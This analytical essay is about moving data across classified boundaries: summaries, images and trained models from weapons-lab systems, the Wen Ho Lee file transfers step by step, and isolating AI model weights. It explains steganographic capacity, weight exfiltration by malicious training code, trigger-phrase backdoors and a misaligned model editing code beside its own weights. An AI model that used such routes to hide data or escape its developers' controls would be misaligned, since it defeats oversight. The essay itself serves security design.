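Most people who need a result outside don't need the full terabyte. A table of 20 numbers may be enough, and two classifiers can read that in a few minutes.

But a summary can be more sensitive than most of the data behind it. A summary of a weapon simulation that gives only the weapon's yield is far more sensitive than a longer one that lists the running time, memory and number of processors. A classifier has to judge what a summary reveals, however short it is.

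A small, fixed format does limit how much someone can smuggle out. If each of the 20 entries is a whole number from 0 to 999, the table can carry at most

20 × log₂(1,000) ≈ 200 bits,

or 25 bytes. The same table with full 8-byte numbers could carry 160 bytes. Rounding therefore removes most of the digits in which a user could hide a message. But 25 bytes is still enough for a yield, or for a 128-bit encryption key.

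*From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) gives a summary of this kind about training language models at the three weapons laboratories. It charts training speed on up to 32 nodes for runs that used public scientific papers. For the classified machines, which include El Capitan, it reports that staff deployed the system and used it to train models, but it gives no comparable speeds. Other researchers can learn from the public runs how well the software scales, so the laboratories didn't have to release the classified figures.

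### Releasing a picture

Another way to reduce a large result is to turn it into a picture. A reviewer can take in a million pixels at a glance and spot a suspicious shape much faster than in a table of coordinates. That should help the designated classifiers who review images and movies at Livermore. The ASC Image Library, an archived, unclassified collection from the weapons simulation programme, includes pictures of fires, a turbine, a rocket booster and solidifying tantalum.

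A graphic that Sandia used to advertise its SIERRA simulation software is a much harder case. It appears to show a warhead inside a re-entry vehicle, with nested cylinders where a thermonuclear weapon would have its second stage. The only official depiction of such a weapon is two circles in a box. Wellerstein (2024), in *Did Sandia use a thermonuclear secondary in a product logo?*, found the graphic in at least half a dozen presentations, mostly from about 2007 to 2011. One was for a meeting in Luxembourg.

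Wellerstein, who writes about the history of nuclear secrecy, thinks it nearly impossible that reviewers missed something so obvious so many times. He concludes that they judged the picture unclassified, perhaps because it shows an approved stand-in shape. A 2014 article captioned a very similar picture "intentionally simplified mesh" of a nuclear weapon body. He still finds the choice strange, since even the appearance of a leak can cause a political scandal.

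Pavel Podvig, a reader of Wellerstein's post, asked whether the first approval could have been a mistake that everyone afterwards took as proof that the picture was unclassified. Wellerstein doubted it, but Sinkula's Los Alamos handbook shows how such a mistake could spread. It allows derivative classifiers to pass information that is identical to something the department has officially released as unclassified. If later reviewers rely on the first approval, only one of the six approvals may reflect a real judgement.

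Laboratories can avoid much of this difficulty by simulating an object they know is harmless. Wellerstein describes an American "multipurpose test object" and a British assembly called MACE. Both resemble weapons closely enough to test a code without revealing a real design. A reviewer can compare a picture of one of these objects with its known shape.

Pictures can also carry information that a reviewer can't see. An image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has three colour values per pixel. Someone who changed only the last bit of each value could hide about 780 kilobytes, or 260 pages of text, with no visible effect. Shrinking the image and compressing it again would destroy most simple messages hidden this way, but it wouldn't remove secrets in the visible picture, such as a colour scale that lets a reader turn each shade back into a pressure.

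### Models trained on secret results

A machine-learning model can also condense a large set of results, but nobody can read the model as they would a table or a picture. In *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy*, Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues (2023) set out plans for two kinds of model at the weapons laboratories. One, called a surrogate, learns from many simulations to predict the result of a new one. Surrogates had run up to a thousand times faster than direct simulation with a limited loss of accuracy. The other is a language model tuned on classified data to help weapons designers, especially new employees, learn from earlier work.

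Chandler, the prototype that the laboratories trained together, is also a language model. Training changes its weights in response to the laboratories' documents, whereas giving a finished model a secret document to read leaves its weights unchanged. In March 2026, The Decoder reported that the Pentagon was planning to let AI companies train models on classified data, which their models had previously only been allowed to read.

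The weights of a large model would certainly fail the outward review at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, because they are a binary file. Converting them to text would get around the format rule but wouldn't make them readable. At ten characters a number, the 70 billion weights of the largest model in the project would fill about 230 million pages. Unlike a number in a simulation table, a single weight has no unit and doesn't correspond to a place in a simulated object.

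The weights are also large enough to hold a lot of secret data. *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) gives the size of the 70-billion-weight model as about 130 gigabytes. (The slides describe this as 32-bit storage, but the size matches 16-bit storage; 32-bit weights would need about 280 gigabytes.) Sandia's initial share of the training data was about 150 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. At four characters a token, that is 600 megabytes, less than 1% of the size of the model.

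One person could read those 600 megabytes in under two years, so reviewing the training data would be far easier than reviewing the weights. The most convincing reason to call a model unclassified is that everything it learned from was unclassified. Even then, a classifier would have to consider whether the documents together are classified as a compilation.

If some of a model's training data was secret, someone with the weights may be able to recover part of it. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2022) showed that in some cases the weights alone are enough to reconstruct a significant fraction of the training examples. This means training doesn't always make the data unrecoverable, but the networks studied were simple ones that sort images into two classes, so the result doesn't show that anyone could do the same to a large language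 model.

The laboratories already have to consider this risk when they exchange weights. A server averages the weights from all three after each round of training, so it holds both the weights a laboratory started with and the ones it returned. The difference between them depends on that laboratory's private data. Kotevska and colleagues rely on release reviews and other controls to manage the risk, and they acknowledge that nobody has validated ways of measuring such leakage at the largest scale. According to Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025), a memorandum among the three laboratories permits the exchange, and researchers are still studying how to stop the model from memorising the data. Permission to exchange weights among the laboratories doesn't imply that the weights could go to an unclassified computer.

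One possible safeguard is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit the influence of any one record. In its simplest form, a training method M has privacy level ε if

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

for every set S of possible models and every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. With ε at 0.1, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most about 11%.

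Differential privacy protects a hospital patient who appears in one record much better than it protects a weapon that appears in 1,000 simulations. For k related records, the limit becomes e^(kε), which here is e^100 and too large to be useful. The laboratory could treat all 1,000 simulations as one record, but then the model could learn very little about that weapon. Kotevska and colleagues also warn that differential privacy can make models much less useful, and that researchers have tested the better versions only in controlled settings.

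A surrogate's predictions may be more dangerous than any training data it has memorised. *Fusing restricted information* (2017) describes the goal as a model "strong enough to be useful, but weak enough" to reveal no secret. A surrogate that predicts a weapon's yield from its dimensions can't be both. Even if it contained none of its training examples, anyone who had it could try thousands of designs and see which worked best, and a more accurate surrogate would reveal more. I see no good reason to guard it less carefully than the code it imitates.

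Testing the model's answers can find secrets but can't show that there are none. If 10,000 random questions produce no answer that reveals a secret, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 10,000 such questions would. But someone with the weights could ask a million questions, choose them more cleverly and retrain the model to reveal more.

The existing classification rules seem to cover model weights. Sinkula's definition of a document includes the contents of computer memory and the output of programs, whatever their physical form. But if no guide covers a particular model, the question goes to the Energy Department.

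It is harder to tell what the Energy Department would answer. ISOO (2026), the office that oversees the government's classification system, told agencies to include guidance on AI in their policies for classified information. Its notice concerns ordinary national security information, whereas the Energy Department makes decisions about Restricted Data. The department's detailed weapons guides aren't public, so it may already have a rule for trained models that outsiders can't see.

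In *Before You Can Ask the Question, You Have to Own the Data*, a contractor's account of a 2026 panel for national laboratory computing staff, Ian Lee describes classification guidance as often incomplete and inconsistent between laboratories. The panel also had no settled answer on who controls a model trained on several laboratories' classified data, so a laboratory that contributed data might object to a release even if another laboratory's classifiers were satisfied.

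A small model could be an exception. If a surrogate is a formula with five fitted constants, a classifier can read it, ask what each constant represents and check whether a guide covers it. A formula for the strength of ordinary steel might well pass, even if someone fitted it on a classified computer. There is currently no comparable way to justify a decision that a model with billions of weights and secret training data is unclassified. The laboratory can keep the weights inside and submit individual answers for review before releasing them. Two classifiers can read a page of text, though they may not be able to tell which secret documents influenced it.

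## The Wen Ho Lee transfers and the rules that followed

At Los Alamos in 1993, a cleared scientist could move a file off the classified side by typing a command that declared it unclassified. Nobody had to review the file first. Wen Ho Lee used this procedure in 1993 and 1994 to put 19 archives of weapons codes and data on a system that anyone with his user number and password could reach from the internet. His transfers are the best-documented failure of the classification boundary because they led to a criminal case and then a Senate inquiry.

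### One file store for every network

Los Alamos kept most of its long-term files in a central store called the Common File System. The laboratory's largest computers had no permanent storage, so a scientist who wanted to keep a result had to send it to the central store. *A Network File Storage System* (Collins, Devaney and Willbanks, 1982) describes a store that served 28 computers and held 480,000 files, or about 640 gigabytes.

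The laboratory had already split its computers into separate networks for classified, administrative and open work, and most machines were physically part of only one network. The file store served all three, and software kept each network's files apart. Sharing one large store cost less than running several small ones and let every network use a file without keeping its own copy.

By 1993 Los Alamos had four colour-coded partitions, including green, which was open, and red, which was secure. According to the indictment in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, every stored file had a colour and a classification level. Red files could exist only in red directories, but green files could be in green or red directories.

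Los Alamos also needed a way to move files down from red to green. The red partition had more computing power, so scientists in X Division, the weapons design division where Lee worked, often ran unclassified problems there and then wanted the results back. They used a computer called Machine C to move the files down. In *Statement for the Record*, their joint account to the Senate, Attorney General Reno and FBI Director Freeh (2000) accepted that this was a legitimate use and the reason Machine C existed.

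### How the files got out

Lee had a Q clearance and an account on the red partition, so he didn't have to break into anything. A government chart, *Steps Required to Down-Partition, Download, and Create Tapes*, divides what he did into six steps. The table lists each step with what he needed to complete it.

| What Lee did | What he needed |
|---|---|
| Logged on to the red partition | His password and his "Z number", which identified him as a user |
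| Saved a file by typing "SAVE" and "CL=U" (classification level equals unclassified) | Only his own declaration |
| Lowered the file through Machine C to an open computer called Rho | A Q clearance, a red machine and a file marked unclassified |
| Saved it in a green directory | A file already lowered to green |
| Logged on to a colleague's computer outside X Division | The colleague's log-on details |
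| Copied the file to tape | A tape drive and a cartridge |

Afterwards, according to prosecutors, he usually deleted the copies in his red directory that he had marked as unclassified.

In 1993, X Division scientists didn't have their own tape drives. To make a tape there, Lee would have needed help from one of the division's computer specialists, who might have asked what was on it. He went instead to a colleague in T Division, who had a tape drive on his workstation and taught Lee how to use it. That workstation couldn't access the red partition, but by then the files were on the green one.

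Physical security was also much weaker there. X Division had a fence and guards. Dat's *FBI uses computer forensics in case against Lee* reports FBI testimony that the colleague's workstation was in a trailer whose doors people often left open around the clock. The colleague also wrote his log-on name and password on a piece of paper for Lee. So X Division's strict security didn't protect its files once they were in a store that far less secure offices could reach.

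The files came to more than 806 megabytes, according to the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Department of Justice Oversight's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001). Reno and Freeh said that this was equivalent to 400,000 pages and that the copying took nearly 40 hours spread over 70 days. Lee put 17 of the 19 archives on nine 150-megabyte tapes.

That is a lot of paper but very little data: storing a single moment of the unclassified ARES run on El Capitan would take nearly 10,000 times as much space. Lee's archives were valuable because they held codes, input decks and physical data together, and a user with all three could produce new output. One archive contained a version of a design code for ordinary Sun workstations. This version lacked some of the physics in the supercomputer version, but prosecutors said it was usable "as is".

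### Nobody checked the marking

Machine C checked how a user had marked a file, but not the file's contents. Los Alamos made the cleared user responsible for verifying that the file was unclassified, so the same person chose, reviewed, marked and moved it.

The extra commands were a reasonable guard against accidents. Pressing the wrong key didn't move a red file into a green directory, and Reno and Freeh said that Lee spent hours on failed attempts before he worked out the process. But the commands couldn't stop a person who was willing to type them, or catch a scientist's sincere misjudgment of a file, since nobody else would look at it.

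A second person could have stopped these transfers without reading 400,000 pages. Lee hadn't disguised the contents of the files, so any weapons physicist who opened one of the input decks would have recognised it. X Division scientists did recognise the files in 1999, and had suspected what they were from their names alone.

Los Alamos had a monitoring system, called NADIR, that built profiles of normal computer use and flagged departures from them. It flagged Lee's transfers in 1993, as a Los Alamos witness told the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Department of Justice Oversight, but no one acted on the flag.

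The Energy Department explained that about 180 users a week exceeded NADIR's thresholds. NADIR was new, and many scientists were moving data at the time because the laboratory was changing its computer systems. These circumstances help explain the failure, but reviewing 180 alerts a week was feasible. At 15 minutes each, they would have taken an analyst 45 hours, slightly more than one full-time job. The subcommittee suggested checking the flagged names against a list of people already under investigation, which would have been less work. Lee would have been on that list from 1994, when the FBI opened an inquiry into his contacts with a Chinese weapons scientist. By the time the subcommittee asked, NADIR's records for 1994 were missing.

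In April 1995 Lee signed two agreements consenting to searches of his computers, Senator Richard Bryan said at the hearing published as the U.S. Senate's *The Wen Ho Lee Matter* (2001), but nobody searched them for almost four years.

The transfers were discovered in March 1999, while the FBI was investigating whether Lee had given China information about the W-88 warhead. Agents searched his office with his consent and found a one-page list of files in a directory called "kf1". A physicist from X Division saw that the directory was on the open side and that the file names referred to weapons. Lee had deleted more than 360 files in the previous weeks, but the laboratory recovered the contents of kf1 from the archives of the Common File System. The same records of user numbers and file movements let investigators reconstruct each transfer, but they were put to use five years late.

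Los Alamos also failed to tell staff when it withdrew his access. Officials barred Lee from X Division in December 1998. In January he asked the computer help desk to restore his secure account. The staff there didn't know why it had stopped working, and they turned it back on. Reno and Freeh reported that he then deleted files from the X Division server.

### A shorter route in 1997

In 1997, Lee made one more tape, which investigators called Tape N. It contained the current version of the laboratory's most up-to-date code for designing a weapon's first stage, an input file for a specific modern device, and data for comparing the code's results with experiments.

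By then the route through Machine C was no longer available, because Los Alamos had stopped using the machine in 1994. From 1995 the laboratory also ran the red and green parts of the Common File System on separate networks. If Lee had needed to repeat his earlier method, he would have found it harder.

He didn't need to, because Los Alamos had also begun to let users attach tape drives directly to secure computers. Lee attached one in his own division and copied the files straight to tape. He no longer had to mark anything as unclassified, move it to the green side or borrow a colleague's workstation, and he didn't need a specialist's help.

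The laboratory had separated its networks, but it then added a convenience for users that made it possible to bypass the separation. Even a perfect one-way link would not have kept Tape N from leaving, because someone could carry the tape out in a pocket without any software recording it.

### What the two sides said about it

Prosecutors charged Lee in December 1999 with 59 counts, many of which required proof that he meant to injure the United States or help a foreign country. The FBI had no direct evidence that he had given the files to anyone, so the government relied on circumstantial evidence. Reno and Freeh pointed out that he had gathered whole sets of codes and data that his job didn't require, and that colleagues could think of no legitimate reason to put them on tape. Investigators also found three classified documents in his office with the markings removed, in one case by cutting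 the tops and bottoms off the pages. After losing his access, he tried 18 times to get into X Division, once at 3:30 a.m. on Christmas Eve. He began deleting the files three days after an FBI interview.

His lawyers suggested that a scientist might want copies just to avoid opening and closing a safe every day. In Lee's *Memorandum Concerning the Use, Relevance, and Admissibility of the Information* (2000), they argued that nearly all the files' contents were in the open literature or could be worked out from it. They added that some files had flaws, none came with a user manual, and the input decks lacked many details that a manufacturer would need.

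When Lee moved the 19 archives, all of them carried only the PARD label, which was for handling output too voluminous to sort, and this became the best-known defence point. The label came up almost by accident at a bail hearing in December 1999, when a prosecutor asked a witness what it meant and she said it was level five. According to a newspaper report in FAS's *April 2000 News* (2000), the defence didn't pursue the answer then and only later learned that the scale went up to nine.

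After Lee lost his job, the Energy Department classified 15 of the archives and Tape N as Secret, and the other four archives as Confidential. In *Renewed Motion of Dr. Wen Ho Lee for Pretrial Release*, Holscher, Cline and Hollander (2000) noted that none was Top Secret, which they found hard to reconcile with the prosecution's description of the files as "crown jewels" that could change the global balance of power.

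The PARD label helps Lee in that it shows Los Alamos hadn't treated these files as its most closely guarded secrets. The Congressional Research Service's *China* likewise describes the information as "not classified at the time". But a file can contain Restricted Data without being marked correctly. PARD was also a strange label for source codes and input decks, which a physicist can read and recognise. Neither the PARD label nor the "unclassified" label Lee replaced it with was based on a review of the files.

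Judge James Parker found the evidence more mixed as the case went on. He wrote in his *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, 2000) that Lee had acted deliberately. But Lee had given the files obvious names, left them on the open system until 1999, and asked the help desk how to delete them. He apparently also knew that NADIR was running. This behavior doesn't fit a careful spy very well, though it also fits someone who was confident that nobody would look.

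The weapons scientists who testified disagreed about why Lee had made the tapes. John Richter, who had worked at Los Alamos for 40 years, thought stupidity was the best explanation. Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia, called it a malevolent act because of the care that had gone into assembling the tapes. Parker found them all credible. But an FBI agent had to correct his earlier testimony that Lee had told the T Division colleague he wanted to download a résumé. The colleague had told investigators that Lee asked to download "some files".

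On 13 September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count, unlawful retention of national defence information, and Parker sentenced him to the 278 days he had already spent in jail, much of it in solitary confinement. Parker told him, "I believe you were terribly wronged by being held in custody pretrial," and apologised for having ordered it. He also said Lee had committed a serious crime and deserved punishment, according to the transcript in Parker's *Statement of Judge In Los Alamos Case* (2000).

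Reno and Freeh defended the plea bargain as the best chance of learning what had happened to seven missing tapes. They also feared that a trial would expose weapons secrets, because Parker had ruled for the defence on the use of classified evidence. Lee's lawyers said he had destroyed the tapes. Just before the plea, he disclosed he had also made copies of them, so 14 or more tapes could be missing.

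Some of Lee's colleagues believed the government had singled him out because he was born in Taiwan. Reno and Freeh denied it, and the Senate subcommittee called the allegation unfounded. But the subcommittee severely criticized the investigation and thought Lee's harsh treatment in jail raised the question of whether officials were trying to force a confession.

The design of the boundary was at fault, whatever Lee's motives were. A spy, a job-seeker or a scientist who disliked using safes could have followed the same six steps, and the computers would have responded the same way to each.

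### Which changes came before the discovery

Several of the most important rule changes came before anybody knew what Lee had done, so not every later rule was a response to him. Lowe's *Affidavit* (1999), an FBI agent's search-warrant application, gives some of the dates.

| Date | Change at Los Alamos | Could it be a response to the discovery? |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Machine C goes out of use | No |
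| 1995 | The file store splits into separate red and green networks | No |
| 1996 | A new transfer system, Mercury, records the names of files moved to the open side | No |
| April 1999 | Classified computing stops for two weeks, and new transfer rules follow | Very likely |

The first three may have belonged to the general rebuilding of the laboratory's computers that the Energy Department used to explain NADIR's many alerts.

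From 1994 to 1996, the only way to move a file from the closed side to the open side was to carry it on a floppy disk or a tape cartridge. Mercury was an improvement because it left a record, but it recorded only file names, which users choose. Lee's file names were so revealing that someone reading such a list might have caught him, but a more careful person could have called a weapons code "budget". Los Alamos also continued to allow disks and cartridges alongside Mercury, so a user could avoid its records by using those instead.

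The changes of 1999 went further. On 2 April, days after Los Alamos finished recovering Lee's files, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson suspended classified computing at all three weapons laboratories. He lifted the suspension two weeks later. *Statement by Secretary of Energy Bill Richardson* (Richardson, 1999) lists what the laboratories had done in the meantime. They had installed hardware barriers between classified and unclassified systems, including tamper-proof seals over hard drives. Two people now had to authorise the transfer of an unclassified file from a classified computer. The laboratories had also tightened need-to-know controls, and they had until the end of that week to start automatically scanning outgoing email and unclassified files for classified content.

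Two of these measures address weaknesses Lee had used. The second authorisation stopped users from declaring a file unclassified and moving it alone, although it helps only if the second person looks at the file. The scans could have found his archives during the five years they were on the open side, since a program can search for the names of known weapons codes. Neither measure would have caught Tape N, but the hardware barriers might have if they covered the sockets for tape drives as well as the hard disks.

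Richardson opened his statement by confirming the Los Alamos transfers and then said that the new barriers would prevent such transfers in future, which is good evidence that the barriers were linked to the Lee case. But in January 2000 John Gilligan, another Energy Department official, denied that the case was driving the department's security work, according to Route Fifty's *Energy labs tighten up* (2000). He said the programme addressed a broader set of issues than any one incident. Both men could be right if the department had long wanted tighter rules and the discovery of the transfers made them urgent.

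It is harder to tell when independent review began. Livermore's manual from the early 2000s had derivative classifiers inspect outgoing files, and today two of them must agree before a file leaves. The requirement for a second classifier probably comes partly from the two-person rule of April 1999.

The new rules had drawbacks. Douglass Post, who led a group of about 100 weapons scientists at Livermore, told Route Fifty that his staff were discouraged. He said the suspensions of work and the delays in issuing clearances and classified computer accounts were among the things making it hard to recruit and keep people. Competition from Silicon Valley added to the difficulty.

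### Disks that went missing

Tighter rules for file transfers did not solve the problem that Tape N had exposed. As long as people could store secrets on portable media, someone had to know where every item was.

Some officials had wanted better control of disks for years. A witness at a 1999 House hearing complained about resistance to even simple precautions, such as using a different size of floppy disk for classified computers. A disk that doesn't fit an unclassified machine is a cheap and effective guard against mistakes. It would do much less to stop someone who can buy a second drive, and office supply stores sold the cartridges that Los Alamos commonly used for transfers.

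In May 2000, while Lee was in jail, Los Alamos staff discovered that two hard drives with sensitive nuclear information were missing. The laboratory didn't report the loss to the Energy Department until June. The drives belonged to a team that responds to nuclear emergencies, and searchers later found them behind a photocopier near the vault where they belonged. Richardson commissioned a review, *Science and Security*, on 13 June. The loss had nothing to do with Lee, but Reno and Freeh listed it among their reasons for accepting a plea, because it might have made security at Los Alamos look lax.

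In December 2003 the laboratory lost track of ten more disks marked as classified. Officials thought staff had probably destroyed them, as intended, without recording it. They believed the disks held budget and personnel information and no weapons data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *10 Missing Disks Prompt Los Alamos to Halt Some Work*. The University of California, which ran Los Alamos, stopped staff from handling classified disks while they retrained. A spokesman expected the halt to last about two weeks.

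Seven months later, in July 2004, two more disks were reported missing from a small safe in a hallway, near a soft drink machine. The Los Angeles Times' *Procedures at Los Alamos Questioned* described the safe as working on an honour system. Eleven employees knew the combination, the official custodian sat out of sight of the safe, and about 200 people could enter the building. All 11 employees denied taking the disks.

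They were telling the truth. The Energy Department concluded in January 2005 that somebody had recorded bar codes for two disks that never existed, and the FBI agreed, according to AP's *Critical Los Alamos Security Report Released* (2005). By then the search had led to a near-total shutdown of the laboratory.

Nobody stole a secret in that episode, but it was still a serious failure. An inventory is useful because a missing item should indicate a problem. If it includes disks that never existed and doesn't record that others were destroyed, staff can't tell a theft from a clerical error without a long investigation. They may also start to assume that the next missing disk is another clerical error.

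The laboratories then tried to remove most of the disks. After early 2006, Los Alamos National Laboratory converted its classified offices to "diskless" computing, on orders from the Energy Department and NNSA. Workstations without their own disks drew files over the red network from a secure central repository, and staff could no longer write to portable media in their offices. Charlotte Lindsey, who headed the project, said all writeable media would stay in access-controlled locations. The disks that went missing in 2003 and 2004 are a more likely cause of the change than the Lee case, but the change addressed both problems. A scientist who wanted a tape or a disk had to go to a controlled room for it, much as Lee would have had to ask X Division's computer specialist in 1993.

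## Writing training code outside a cluster that holds the weights

The weapons laboratories' arrangement has an obvious appeal for an AI developer that fears theft of its weights. The developer could keep the weights on an isolated cluster while its engineers carried on writing training code, the program that produces the weights, on ordinary computers with the internet at hand. The argument goes like this:

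1. Programmers can develop complex code without the secret data it will work on.
2. A one-way link can bring that code to the secret data within minutes.
3. An AI developer can therefore isolate its weights and leave its programmers where they are.

The laboratories have shown that the first two statements hold for many weapons codes. Teams build and test ARES and MARBL on unclassified machines, and Livermore's link usually delivers a file in 10 to 15 minutes. Whether the conclusion follows depends on how closely an AI company resembles a weapons laboratory.

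Testing code outside is easier for an AI company in one respect. A weapons programmer working outside has to test the code on something other than the weapon, such as a Sedov blast wave. A model's weights are random numbers before training starts, so the AI company has no secret object to leave out. An engineer can run nearly the same program outside on public text, with fewer layers and processors, and get a small working model that isn't worth stealing. This test is much closer to the real run than a weapons team can get with a proxy application.

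The other differences mostly count against the argument.

### Training code is a secret too

Training code has layers, as a weapons code does. The bottom layers are public libraries for arithmetic and for spreading work over many processors. The top layers contain the company's own methods: the model's architecture (the structure that the weights fit into), the mixture of training data, and hundreds of settings found by expensive trial and error. These settings resemble the "knobs" in a weapons code, because a single number can be the result of many experiments.

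RAND (2024), a research organisation, framed this discussion with a report on securing model weights, based partly on interviews with 32 experts. The report identified 38 ways to attack and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, SL1 keeps out amateurs, SL3 is meant to stop cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and SL5 is for a company that is a priority target of a state.

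RAND left source code out of its scope, but its reasons for concentrating on weights are relevant here. Weights are large, and most people who use a model never need to read them. The architecture is much smaller, so someone could send it over a network or memorize it, and many more people need to know it. In a later report on protecting insights like these, RAND found them far harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people.

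A million lines of code at 40 characters a line take up 40 megabytes, while a model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes, or 50,000 times as much. If a limit on outgoing data were strict enough to make stealing the weights take years, the code could still get out in about an hour.

The risk of leaving training code outside the cluster depends on who might steal it. Code without weights is of little use to a criminal gang, which would still have to find the data and pay for the training. RAND cited a reported computing cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, compared with an estimated half a cent or less to produce a thousand tokens with a finished model. A state with its own data centres can afford the training, and good methods would improve every model it trains afterwards, whereas a stolen model becomes outdated. The laboratories' arrangement therefore suits a company that mainly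 fears losing one finished model much better than a company whose lead consists of knowing how to make the next one.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) takes the second view. It is a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The standard is meant to protect against an adversary comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It lists AI research and software among the assets to protect, alongside the weights, and places the programmers inside the boundary too.

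Their design has two layers. The outer layer, the SL5 Network, is not connected to any external network. Engineers write code and run experiments there, and the network can extend over encrypted lines to offices in a city such as San Francisco. Inside it are the "Weight Enclaves", which run only tested and signed code and are the only systems with direct access to the protected weights. Thiergart and colleagues keep the laboratories' idea of writing code on one side of a boundary and running it on the other, but they isolate both sides.

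This is very inconvenient. Every place with access to the outer network has to be a hardened room without wireless devices and normally without windows. Only people with the highest of five internal clearances may enter unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. The weapons laboratories avoid much of this inconvenience by doing their unclassified programming outside. An AI company that moved all its programmers inside would lose some of them.

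As a compromise, an AI company could divide its code, as Sandia does with a base project outside and an extension inside. Engineers would write the general training code on ordinary machines and keep a few valuable methods in a separate project on the isolated side. The company would then have to decide which methods are valuable. The laboratories have classification guides and people trained to apply them. An AI company would have to write its own guide, in a field where a method that seems minor may turn out to be its main advantage a month later.

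### Faults that need the full cluster

A small outside cluster will miss some faults however faithfully it runs the code. Suppose a fault strikes one processor in 10,000 on any given day. The chance of seeing it in a day's test on n processors is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

which is about 1% for 100 processors and 86% for 20,000. The engineers outside would need more than two months of continuous testing to have an even chance of seeing a fault that the full cluster meets almost daily. Other faults depend on time or on the model's size. A rounding error may build up over weeks, for instance, or a setting that works for a small model may make a large one unstable.

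The weapons laboratories have this difficulty too, since Tuolumne is too small to repeat the largest runs on El Capitan. They can manage because a cleared programmer can walk to a classified workstation, read the error message and try a repair there. The laboratories bring in most of the code over the one-way link, and people inside finish it.

An AI company that copied the link but had no engineers inside would be missing half of the system. It would also have trouble providing those engineers, because it can't grant Q clearances. Thiergart and colleagues propose a private version of the clearance process, with a disclosure form modelled on the government's, but they concede that private vetting has limits and leave open whether companies will need the government's help.

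They also ban interactive programming inside the Weight Enclaves, whereas the laboratories would allow it. The ban makes sense because a person who can type commands there can copy the weights. But an engineer who found a fault there would have to repair it in the outer network and send the new version back through testing and signing, so the most awkward faults, those that occur only inside the enclaves, would be the slowest to repair.

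If the cluster holds a model that is good at programming, the company could have the model read the error, write the repair and test it. No message would have to leave the cluster, and no programmer would need a background investigation to work inside it. I think this is the most important difference between the AI case and the laboratories' experience. It would remove most of the delay, but it would also let a model change code that runs beside its own weights. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, as a kind of insider threat, though their draft has no measures specific to it. They expect models to write and run research experiments, but in confined environments outside the enclaves.

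### A working day at Livermore's speeds

Suppose, then, that an engineer who can't enter the cluster sends in a new version of the training code, it crashes, and the engineer needs to see the error message. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gives times for two parts of this trip: up to 15 minutes for the file to go in, and one to two hours for a tape to come out after the review. The wait for reviewers has no published figure, so assume an hour for finding them and having them read the message. The round trip then takes

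15 + 60 + (60 to 120) = 135 to 195 minutes.

In an eight-hour day, an engineer can make two or three round trips if the program crashes instantly, but only two if it takes half an hour to load and crash.

A fault that takes ten attempts to find would therefore occupy most of a week, whereas someone working inside might find it in an afternoon. Assuming each of 20,000 processors costs $2 an hour, leaving the whole cluster idle during a three-hour trip would also cost $120,000. A sensible developer would go back to the last working version and look for the fault on a small part of the cluster, but some faults appear only when the whole cluster is in use.

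Automation would help with some steps much more than others.

| Change | One round trip | Trips in eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2¼ to 3¼ hours | 2 or 3 |
| Inward transfer becomes instant | 2 to 3 hours | 2 to 4 |
| No wait for reviewers | 1¼ to 2¼ hours | 3 to 6 |
| Outward link takes 15 minutes instead of tape | 1½ hours | 5 |
| Outward link and no wait for reviewers | 30 minutes | 16 |

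Speeding up the inward link would hardly help. Replacing the tape with a second one-way link, pointing outwards, would help more, and it needn't weaken the review, because the new link could carry only files that the reviewers had already approved. But it would also be a permanent electronic route out of the cluster, and a fault in the software guarding it could let other files through, whereas a tape stays in its drive until somebody moves it.

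The wait for reviewers is harder to remove, though better organisation can shorten it. Under Livermore Computing's instructions, any classifier can take over an unfinished review from a colleague in the same pool, so a file need not wait for one particular person. The wait would disappear only if a program approved the messages. This might be reasonable if each message could contain only a choice from a fixed list of known errors and a line number, but an engineer chasing an unfamiliar fault usually wants the details that such a list leaves out.

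The calculation also assumes that nobody reads new code before it goes in, as is the case at Livermore. An hour of checks on entry would reduce the number of trips to one or two a day. For an engineer who has access to both sides and so needs no outward transfer, it would lengthen each cycle from 15 minutes to 75. Much of the speed of the laboratories' inward link comes from omitting these checks.

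### Imported code runs beside the weights

Livermore can leave virus checks to its users partly because most of what comes out is plain text that two people have read. An AI developer could not omit such checks as safely, because a training cluster produces far too many measurements and logs for people to read, and its main product, a trained model, may eventually leave too.

The developer also can't use file permissions to keep bad training code away from the weights. Training code reads all the weights, adjusts them slightly, and repeats this many thousands of times, so malicious code in that loop already has every permission it needs. It could copy the weights to a place with a route out, or change the training so that the model misbehaves when its input contains a certain phrase. A weapons physicist can compare a suspicious result with data from an old nuclear test, but nobody has a record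 of the correct behavior for everything a new model might do.

A checker at the entrance to the cluster has to look for honest mistakes in code as well as sabotage. Training often includes programs that run or grade what the model writes, and a flaw in one of them could let the model's output take control of the machine. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that when OpenAI tightened its research systems in August 2026, its stricter isolation also covered software that could be compromised while processing model outputs.

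In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose that all outside data, including code, arrive first in a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Automated screening then passes a file or quarantines it, and people review the quarantined files, or a sample of them if there are too many. They also propose stricter thresholds for training data and for the code that runs the infrastructure.

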